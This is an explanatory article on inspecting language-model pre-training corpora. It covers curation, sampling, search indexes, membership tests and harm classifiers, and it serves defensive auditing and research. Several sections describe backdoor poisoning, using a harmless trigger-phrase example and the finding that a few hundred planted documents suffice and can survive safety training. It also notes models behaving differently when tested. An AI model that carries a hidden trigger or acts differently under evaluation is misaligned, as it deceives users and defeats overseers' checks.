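# Inspecting Pre-training Data to Anticipate Model Risks and Find Backdoor Data

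## What pre-training data is and why it is inspected for risk

Pre-training data is the text, and often the images, that an AI model learns from in the first and largest stage of its training. For a language model, most of it comes from the public web. Developers call the whole collection a corpus, and a current corpus contains billions of documents, far more than any staff could read. It includes encyclopedia articles and program code, but also racist forum threads, fraudulent medical advice and people's home addresses. Someone may also have added a few documents to change the models that learn from them. Developers and outside auditors therefore inspect corpora to anticipate what a model may do wrong and to find examples planted to give it a hidden behaviour.

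### Building a corpus

Most corpora begin with a web crawl, in which a program visits pages, saves them and follows their links to further pages. Developers rarely start from nothing, because the Common Crawl Foundation keeps a large public archive of such crawls. *CORTEX* (2026) notes that anyone, including companies, can use it for free. The archive holds raw web pages, so a developer first has to extract the text from the surrounding code and menus. The developer then filters out most of that text. This sequence of extraction steps and filters is called the curation pipeline.

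*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a document count after each main step in processing its web data. The team started with 104 Common Crawl archives, with pages up to the end of 2024. They used a blocklist to remove spam and pornographic sites. They then used simple rules to remove pages that were very short or very long, full of symbols, or repetitive, and a language classifier to keep only pages containing English. Many of the remaining pages were copies, so the team ran three rounds of deduplication.

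| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 |
| Blocklist, rules and language filter | 38.8 |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |

Fewer than 4 percent of the crawled documents survived filtering. This share depends heavily on what the developer wants. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that filtering for a German-first model reduced a single archive of 2.30 billion documents to under 1.9 million, or 0.08 percent. The language filter alone removed more than 99 percent. Apart from the blocklist, the Olmo web filters target poor or repeated text, so passing them is not evidence that a document is harmless.

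The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how much of each source to include in training. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, chose how much to draw from each, and added other sources. Web pages make up 76 percent of the final mix, academic PDFs 14 percent and program code 7 percent. The rest is mathematics pages, research papers and Wikipedia. Mixing matters to an inspector because it changes how often a given document appears in training. Repetition increased the code portion from 137 billion tokens (the units in which models read text) to 409 billion, while web text shrank from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. On average, a passage of code therefore appeared in training more than five times as often as a passage of web text that was equally common before mixing. A count of harmful documents made before mixing can therefore be a poor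 estimate of how often the model is trained on them.

A token is a short string of characters, often a whole word or part of one, from a list that the developer fixes in advance. In the Olmo web text, a token averages about 4.5 bytes, which is roughly four or five characters of English. Token counts for the same data vary with the list used. *SwaFlow* (2026), a project that trained its own models on the Olmo mix, counted 6.35 trillion tokens where the Olmo team counted 5.93 trillion. Most of the gap comes from the different token list, and a little comes from repeated passages that the SwaFlow team left in. For code, SwaFlow's count is 27 percent higher. Document counts are easier to compare across studies. Six trillion tokens is now a modest amount of training data; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion.

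### What the two stages of training do

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token in a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming, and the habits of every kind of writer in the corpus, including unpleasant ones. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The model encodes each input as a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the model treats as similar tend to have similar representations. Models that handle images are also pre-trained, many of them by learning to match images with the text that accompanied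 them.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, responses that a program can verify. They also train it to decline harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while post-training needs less computing power but a lot of labour. Building the base model took over 90 percent of the computing power used for Olmo 3.

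The stages are not always clearly separated. The Olmo team kept question-and-answer examples out of its main corpus and used them in smaller stages near the end of base-model training, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results. An auditor who receives only the main corpus would miss these examples.

### The proxy argument

Nobody inspects a corpus out of interest in the corpus. Its content serves as a proxy, something measured in place of what one really wants to know, which here is how the model will behave. The reasoning from one to the other has three parts:

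1. Material of a certain kind is in the corpus.
2. The model learns from that material, and so becomes able or inclined to produce something like it.
3. What it learned survives post-training and appears when people use the model.

Suppose an auditor finds many insults aimed at a religious minority in a pre-training dataset. Whether a model learns the hostility depends on how often the insults appeared in training and in what context, since a page that quotes an insult to condemn it has a different effect from one that uses it as an attack. A base model that would continue the insult may also refuse after post-training, or refuse in most situations but still continue it in a few. Counting documents directly shows only that the insults are present. Determining their effect on a model's behavior requires experiments on models, which have produced evidence on both sides.

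Finding dangerous material in pre-training data suggests that a model may be risky, but finding none may be only weak evidence that it is safe, because models might learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether and when they can do so as an open question.

Practitioners still like the argument, for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the evidence for it. One is that checking data before training is cheap compared with developing a model. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most ways of finding out what a model does require having the model. Feedback during training is also slow, and *Open Technical Problems* notes that a curation mistake may come to light only at the end of a long run, when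 fixing it can mean starting over.

Inspecting the data can also widen coverage, because testers can only ask a model the questions that occur to them. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which 75 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes such tests as spot checks that are useful and necessary but prone to missing hazards. In principle, a corpus contains text from which a model could learn behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, and an auditor browsing it may find a genre of text that suggests one. The benefit depends on the method, because an automated classifier with twelve fixed categories of harm can miss harms outside them, just as a test suite with twelve fixed topics can.

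Tests can also miss behaviour even when the testers know roughly what to look for. The 2026 report notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes a good test result harder to trust. A training document, by contrast, doesn't change when someone examines it. Backdoors are the clearest case of behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

### Incidental content and planted data

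Nearly all the troubling material in a corpus is incidental. People wrote it for other people to read, and the web crawl happened to collect it. Examples include forum quarrels, pornographic stories, and bad advice about vaccines. Planted data, which researchers also call poison, consists of examples that someone put in the data to change the trained model.

Attackers plant some data to change a model's behaviour in general, for example to make it favour one brand of phone. They plant backdoor data to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a feature of an image. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, which is what the attacker does to the training data, from the backdoor that this leaves in the model's weights.

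A cooking assistant with a harmless backdoor might give sensible recipes but usually add a limerick when a question contains the words "marmalade lighthouse". The phrase is the trigger and the limerick is the hidden behaviour. If testers ask 10,000 ordinary questions about soup and bread, no limerick appears and the assistant passes. Someone who knows the phrase could ask 100 questions containing it and get 92 limericks, an attack success rate of 92 percent. The hidden behaviour in a real backdoor would be worse. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), for instance, demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts.

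The proxy argument has a different weakness for each kind of material. Incidental content is plentiful and fairly easy to find, but its effect on the model is uncertain, particularly after post-training. Backdoor data is hard to find, because a few hundred documents have been enough to create a backdoor in experiments, and a document's text does not reliably reveal the intention behind it. Provenance, the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since, can help, but much of the web has little such record. An auditor who does find working backdoor data has good reason to worry, because earlier research on sleeper agents, cited in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs*, found that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

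### What official reviews say about data audits

The interim report of 2024 describes data audits, which analyze training data, as one concrete way to examine the choices behind a model. The earlier audits it cites found copyrighted works, hateful speech and memes, malign stereotypes, sexually explicit material, and depictions of sexual violence, including child abuse. They also showed which populations, regions and languages were under-represented. The New York Times drew heavily on one audit in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, and audits also prompted attempts to redact some datasets. The report's main reservation is that training sets are enormous and developers often keep them private, which makes it hard to search them systematically for harmful examples and leaves the origin of the data uncertain.

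All of those findings concern what is in a corpus. That is enough for a copyright claim or for removing illegal images, where the presence of the material is itself the problem, but not for predicting how a model trained on the corpus will behave.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about prediction. It says that filtering training data works against some undesired capabilities. This gives the proxy some indirect support, since removing material would hardly help if the model had learned nothing from it. But filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and the report states that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the resulting capabilities. It adds that harmful text is difficult to identify because whether a text is harmful depends on context. For example, a virology paper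 is ordinary science, but a model trained on many of them may be better able to help with dangerous biology.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, states that harmful data in pre-training sometimes worsens the resulting system's safety and sometimes improves it. If so, an auditor who has counted the toxic documents perfectly may still not know whether they make the system more or less safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) omits this claim and instead points to evidence that the curation of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. The two claims are compatible, because an effect can be large even if its direction is uncertain. The newer document also acknowledges that researchers do not understand which capabilities curation works for, or how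 the contents of the data relate to the capabilities that emerge. It nevertheless recommends that developers share filters for child abuse material and bioweapon protocols, on the ground that no developer gains from having either in its corpus.

### An illustrative corpus

Rates and percentages are hard to picture at this scale, so it helps to work them out for an imaginary corpus of 10 billion documents. That size is realistic, since the full Olmo 3 pool held 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens before mixing, or about 930 tokens per document. At that average, the imaginary corpus contains 9.3 trillion tokens, or about 42 terabytes of text. A person reading one document a minute, without sleep, would need about 19,000 years to finish. Any inspection therefore relies on a sample, software, or both.

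Software of this kind, called a detector, flags some documents and passes the rest. Its recall is the share of the sought documents that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary documents that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged documents that the auditor was looking for, depends on both rates and on how rare the sought documents are. For example, if one in a thousand documents in a 10-billion-document corpus contains some kind of incidental abuse, a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent flags 9 million abusive documents and about 100 million ordinary ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. This precision is low, but people can check a sample of the flags and correct the estimate of how many documents are abusive. If the auditor is instead looking for 1,000 planted documents in the same corpus, a detector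 with the same error rates flags 900 of them and about 100 million ordinary documents, so about one flag in 111,000 is correct.

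## Getting access to a corpus, sampling it and searching it

Anyone with enough disk space can download some corpora in full, including Dolma 3 (used to train the Olmo 3 models), FineWeb (from the AI company Hugging Face) and DCLM (from a group of universities and companies). All three draw mostly or entirely on Common Crawl. The much larger pool that DCLM was filtered from is also public, so an auditor can examine what the filters removed.

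The leading laboratories publish nothing comparable. Most developers that release their models' weights also keep the training data private, and nobody can read the training documents from the weights. The laboratories' own staff can sample and search their corpora, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose or study the models themselves.

### What developers have to disclose

AI developers voluntarily disclose little about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an index that scores developers on transparency, reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and finds that training data is among the subjects on which companies reveal least. Part of the fall may come from changes in the criteria and in the companies scored. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025),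 the project's home page, the team made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three sections. The provider identifies itself, its model and the broad types of data, lists its sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data), and explains how it dealt with limits on text mining and with illegal content. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026,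 none from a major provider.

Nobody could enforce the rule at that time. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models and block their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Commission will not carry out content-level audits, so officials will not read the documents themselves (Mondaq, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

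California's law AB 2013 has required AI developers to disclose information about their training data since January 2026, and it covers systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics they must address, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted works. xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, an appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and the law was still in force at the end of that month.

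The summaries published so far give little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total size only as trillions of tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes Anthropic's first filing as similarly general.

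This kind of summary mainly helps an auditor choose a stand-in for the training corpus. If a developer names Common Crawl and a collection period, the auditor can sample the same archives, but still won't know which pages the developer's filters kept.

### How large a sample has to be

An auditor who has the documents can start by reading a random sample. To estimate what share of a corpus falls into some category, the number of documents needed is

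n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share, d is the acceptable error and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so a guess from a small pilot sample has to do. For a category that makes up 1 percent of documents, and an error of 0.1 percentage points either way, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 38,000 documents. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. For any large corpus, 38,000 documents are as informative about 10 billion as about 10 million.

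Rare documents require a different calculation. If k of the N documents in a corpus are of the kind sought, n random draws all miss them with probability of about (1 − k/N)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when n ≈ 3N/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For a fixed k, the required sample therefore grows in proportion to the corpus. In experiments, 250 planted documents have been enough to install a backdoor. If 250 were hidden among 10 billion, a sample would need about 120 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

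| Aim (95 percent confidence) | Random documents needed | Non-stop reading time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 10% category to within 1 percentage point | 3,500 | 2.4 days |
| Estimate a 1% category to within 0.1 points | 38,000 | 26 days |
| Estimate a 0.1% category to within 0.01 points | 384,000 | 9 months |
| Draw at least one of 10,000 documents among 10 billion | 3 million | 5.7 years |
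| Draw at least one of 250 documents among 10 billion | 120 million | 228 years |

The sample of 120 million would contain three planted documents on average, and the auditor would still have to recognise them. A sample of 38,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of containing any. If an auditor reads 38,000 random documents and finds none of a certain kind, the 95 percent upper limit on their share of the corpus is 3/38,000, so a corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain about 790,000 of them.

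These figures assume a random sample. Corpora usually come as thousands of files, often grouped by source or crawl date, so the first few files can be badly unrepresentative. One simple remedy is to compute a pseudo-random number from each document's identifier and keep the documents whose number falls below a cut-off. A small source may need its own sample. If a forum supplies 0.5 percent of a corpus's documents, only about 190 of 38,000 random documents will come from it. The margins also cover only sampling error, not labelling mistakes by people or content classifiers.

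The auditor also has to decide whether to count documents or tokens, because documents vary enormously in length. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) examined ten corpora and found that the longest document in The Pile, an older open corpus, is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, as much text as about 20,700 average documents in that corpus. In C4, a cleaned set of web pages, nytimes.com has the most documents, but patents.google.com has the most tokens. A model trains on tokens, so an estimate of its exposure should weight documents by length and by how often they are repeated in the mix.

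### Searching and counting a whole corpus

Software can also go through every document. Elazar and colleagues built a set of tools for this and ran it on more than 35 terabytes of text, using one machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory and a separate cluster of computers for search.

Their counting tool reads the whole corpus once and keeps a tally. This is easy for things with a limited number of possible values, such as document lengths or website names, but harder for word sequences or whole documents. Comparing every document in C4 with every other would mean holding all of them in memory, which would take over 800 gigabytes. The tool therefore reduces each text to a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. At 16 bytes each, the hashes of C4's 365 million documents take up about 6 gigabytes. Two different texts can in principle share a hash, but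 when the team repeated the duplicate count with different random settings, none of the more than 7 billion hashes had a different count.

Their search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find "marmalade lighthouse", the trigger phrase of the cooking assistant described earlier, the tool finds the documents on both words' lists and checks whether the words appear next to each other.

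Infini-gram, a search engine from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, instead uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other. The software checks the middle of the list to find which half must contain the phrase, then repeats this with the remaining half. For the imaginary corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens, it needs about 43 steps to find the first occurrence and as many again to find the last, and the distance between them gives the count. Building and storing the index takes most of the resources. At infini-gram's 7 bytes per token, the index would take about 65 terabytes, compared with 42 for the text itself.

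The Allen Institute built OLMoTrace on infini-gram for its own models. The tool takes a model's answer, finds the longer passages that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. The model could have learned the wording from those documents, but it may have got it some other way.

Search works best when the auditor has the exact text. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the questions from 82 published test sets, because a model that has seen a test in training may get an inflated score on it. They did not find most of the test sets, but RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, contained every question from one.

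Searching for a pattern is less reliable. With the team's pattern for phone numbers, 91 of 100 checked matches were phone numbers in OSCAR, a web corpus, but only 9 of 100 were in The Stack, a corpus of program code that contains many other long numbers.

An index also returns only text that matches a query, so auditors have to think of what to search for. An auditor who searches for a slur will miss the misspellings and code words that people use instead, and one who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot search for it. OLMoTrace takes its queries from the model's answers, which doesn't help find a backdoor that hasn't been triggered.

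Tallies can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Elazar and colleagues noticed that nearly 1 percent of the documents in The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long. These were mathematics exercises that someone had cut off at that length. Similar findings helped the Allen Institute fix errors in an earlier version of Dolma while it was still building the corpus. But a pattern must occur very often to stand out in a tally. In C4, even the tenth most common sequence of ten tokens appears about 748,000 times, so a phrase repeated in 250 planted documents would be far down the list.

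### Duplicates

One of the clearest results of counting across whole corpora is that much of the text is duplicated. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In The Pile the share was over 60 percent, partly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. The most frequent duplicates are mundane, such as the 1.8 million copies in OSCAR of a notice asking visitors to register before logging in, and the 213,900 copies in RedPajama of a template entry from a database of plant names.

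The "half are duplicates" figure counts every document that has at least one identical copy, including the one that a developer would keep, so deduplication would remove less than half of the documents. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion documents are duplicates, but they contain 342 million different texts. Keeping one copy of each text would therefore delete about 908 million documents, or 39 percent of the total.

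Duplicates can distort an inspector's figures in either direction. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus are abusive, a share of 1 percent, and 8 of those 10 are copies of a single post. If deduplication leaves 3 abusive documents and halves the other 990 to 495, the abusive share falls to 0.6 percent. If the 10 abusive documents had all been different, the share would have risen to 2 percent.

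Whether to count duplicates depends on the question. The model trains on every copy left in the corpus, so an estimate of its exposure should include them all. To find out how varied the abuse is, or how many authors it had, the auditor should count each text once. It also makes sense to remove duplicates before paying people to read a sample, and to record how many copies each text had.

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash. C4's creators removed its exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues still found clusters of nearly identical pages, such as reverse phone directory entries that differed only in the number. Finding these requires a looser comparison, and the auditor has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates.

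### Choosing what to measure

A search finds only what an auditor looks for, so the auditor needs a way to choose what to look for. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google, proposes one for data about people. The auditor first asks who is in the data, which can be measured by counting names, pronouns, dialects or faces. The next question is what is in the data, meaning its topics, its sexual content, and the places and dates it comes from. The auditor then combines the two to see which groups appear with which content. Because there are too many possible combinations to check, the auditor starts with the most general question, whether the data depicts people at all, and narrows down from there.

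Before each analysis, the auditor records whether it measures the text directly or relies on a classifier's guess, such as a person's apparent age in a photograph, since the classifier may be biased. The auditor also records how much effort the analysis will take, what word lists or software it requires, and why the result would matter for a model. Afterward, the auditor adds the result and the action taken to the same record.

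Díaz and colleagues used this approach to study how C4 depicts older people. Terms for old age occurred about 110,000 times, or roughly once in every 3,300 documents. The words most associated with "elderly" included "dementia", "alzheimer" and "frail", while "ageing" was associated with "wrinkles" and "collagen". A second analysis, which needed a topic classifier, linked "elderly" mainly to medical literature, retirement and assisted living. The team suggested flagging the associations, then considering rebalancing the data if tests of the model also revealed harmful ones. That order is sensible because the effects of rebalancing are so uncertain.

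Under the framework, a developer can delete data, add data, tag undesirable text so that the model learns to recognise it without producing it, choose extra tests for the finished model, publish a warning or decide against using the dataset. The framework is about how people are depicted, so it offers little guidance on subjects such as weapons instructions or planted data. But its practice of recording the reason for a measurement and the planned response beforehand would suit those subjects just as well.

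### Testing whether a closed model saw a text

When the corpus is closed but the model is available, an auditor can test whether a particular text was in the training data. These tests usually rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on better than other text. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence, because simple or formulaic text is easy to predict even if the model was not trained on it.

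*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced a refinement called Min-K% Prob. It looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely, on the theory that an unseen text will usually contain a few words that surprise the model badly, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, improved on this by comparing each token with the alternatives the model was considering at that point. For every token in the text, they compute

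z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. To get μ, one takes the logarithm of the probability of every possible next token and averages these values, weighting each by its own probability. The standard deviation of the same values, with the same weights, is σ. The score of the whole text is the average z of its lowest-scoring tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the test classifies the text as training data.

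To see what the correction does, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only ten tokens and gave the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token was the most likely one, and z is +2. If a single other token has nearly all of the 0.8, that token was much more likely than the actual one, and z is −2. Min-K% Prob doesn't distinguish the two cases because p is the same in both. Min-K%++ is based on the idea that training tends to turn the texts a model learns from into local peaks of probability, where replacing a token makes the text less likely.

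Researchers usually measure such tests by the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50 percent. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, Min-K%++ averaged 77 to 79 percent across five models, and 71 to 76 percent when the passages were paraphrased. However, WikiMIA separates training from non-training passages by date, so the two groups also differ in subject and period, and a test's results may partly reflect those differences.

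MIMIR, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, avoids this by taking both groups from The Pile, one from the part used for training and the other from the part held back. On MIMIR, Min-K%++ averaged 52 percent on the smallest model and 59 percent on the largest, which had 12 billion weights. Program code from GitHub raised the largest model's average, scoring 74 percent while the other six sources averaged 56 percent. The best rival method, which compares the model with a second one, also reached 59 percent, using whichever of eight candidates for the second model gave the best result.

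A result of 59 percent is of little use for deciding whether a single document was in the training data. If the scores of training texts and unseen texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unseen texts would catch only about 9 percent of training texts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method's advantage over Min-K% Prob grew with model size. They expect it to keep growing with larger models, but they did not run MIMIR on models with more than 12 billion weights.

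The test also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial services generally do not provide. Like a search, it needs a text to start from, so an auditor can use it to check whether a model trained on a known forum thread or a suspicious document, but not to list what else was in the corpus. Even a positive result may not mean that the model trained on that exact document, because a model may predict a document well after training on a slightly different version of it.

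## Classifying harmful content and correcting the counts

A search can count a slur or a web address, but no query matches everything people would call hate speech or dangerous medical advice. To measure such categories, an auditor defines them, labels some documents by hand, builds a classifier (software that assigns documents to categories) and runs it over a sample or the whole corpus. The classifier will make mistakes, so the auditor should correct the count for them before reporting it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, followed most of this procedure at Microsoft for Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, but did not correct their counts.

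### Defining the categories

Mendu and colleagues use five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. In each category, they label a page safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses the subject without promoting it, like an encyclopedia article on riots or a guide to recovering from addiction. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps someone commit it, for example by praising terrorism or explaining how to buy drugs on the dark web.

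Many older tools have only two labels, safe and toxic, and may give a page on suicide prevention the same label as one that encourages suicide. The three-way scheme avoids this, but it makes the label depend on intent, which can be hard to judge. The team's classifiers made many of their errors on news reports that quote hateful statements.

### Labelling pages and building a classifier

The researchers started with a million random Common Crawl pages. Most were harmless, so a random sample would have given experts few examples of each harm. To find more, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni pick out any page with even a remote connection to the five harms, which left about 50,000. They built a test set of 491 pages by choosing from these to cover every harm and adding some unrelated pages. Two experts labelled each page separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement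 score (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers then wrote a longer prompt, called TTP, with detailed guidelines and worked examples, and refined it to match the experts' labels. On the test pages, TTP had 87 percent precision and 79 percent recall for toxic content. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had 80 percent precision and 51 percent recall. TTP's recall ranged from 87 percent for sexual content to 57 percent for ideological harm. The prompt worked well only with the model it was written for. With Google's Gemma 2, it found 23 percent of the toxic pages.

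Running a large model over billions of documents is expensive, so the team used TTP to label 3 million pages and trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer reached 88 percent precision and 81 percent recall when tested against TTP's labels, so these figures measure how well it reproduces those labels, including the mistakes. On a separate OpenAI test set of short texts, its precision was 64 percent and its recall 84 percent.

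Another way to save money is to use the large model only for difficult cases. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for post-training data, first runs a cheap toxicity classifier. By default it accepts documents that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and can send the rest to a language model. Harmful documents that the classifier scores too low get through because nothing rechecks them.

### Rates in three corpora

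Mendu and colleagues ran TTP on a million pages from each corpus. The table gives the percentage of pages that TTP labelled toxic, then the percentage it labelled topical.

| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
| Ideological | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
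| Self-inflicted | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Total | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of Common Crawl, and both contain much less toxic sexual content than the raw crawl. But their rates of toxic hate and ideological harm are slightly higher, possibly because their quality filters remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything left. This would also help explain why topical pages are two to three times as common in them as in the raw crawl.

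The 1.6 percent figure for self-inflicted harm in FineWeb looks doubtful because TTP's precision was lowest in that category, at 59 percent, and the test set contained only 12 toxic examples of it.

The team also used text from the labelled pages to test models. Their benchmark, HAVOC, contains 10,376 snippets, which they cut off at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. Six base models with 1 to 27 billion weights continued the snippets, and TTP labelled 26.7 percent of the results toxic. The share was 76 percent when the opening was already toxic, and 12 percent when it was safe or topical. The higher figure is hard to interpret because, for toxic openings, TTP labelled the opening and continuation together, so a model could fail even if it added something harmless. The 12 percent is better evidence of what the models contribute. The team did not compare models trained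 on different data, so the results can't show whether toxic pages in the corpora were the cause.

### Correcting a count for classifier error

The usual correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It uses the classifier's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is the share of ordinary documents that it correctly passes (1 minus the false-positive rate). The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

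flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 2 percent of a corpus. The true rate of harmful documents is then (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.84, or about 1.2 percent. In the imaginary corpus of 10 billion documents, the classifier would flag 200 million. About 119 million documents would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 101 million of them. The other 99 million flags would be false alarms.

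| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 2% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.995 | 1.8% |

Changing the sensitivity by 20 points hardly affects the estimate, but changing the specificity by one point triples it, because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. By that rule, counts from a classifier that flags 2 percent of documents need correcting unless its specificity is above about 99.8 percent.

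Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelling. By the sample-size formula used earlier for reading a corpus, estimating a specificity of 99 percent to within a quarter of a percentage point requires about 6,100 harmless documents. Smaller test sets are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its specificity was 0.968. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2 percent of pairs, the correction gave a negative rate, which the researchers replaced with zero. An auditor with a test set like that could not measure the rate of any of the toxic categories in the table above.

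*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If they add up to exactly 1, the classifier flags the same proportion of harmful documents as harmless ones, so its flags don't help distinguish the two.

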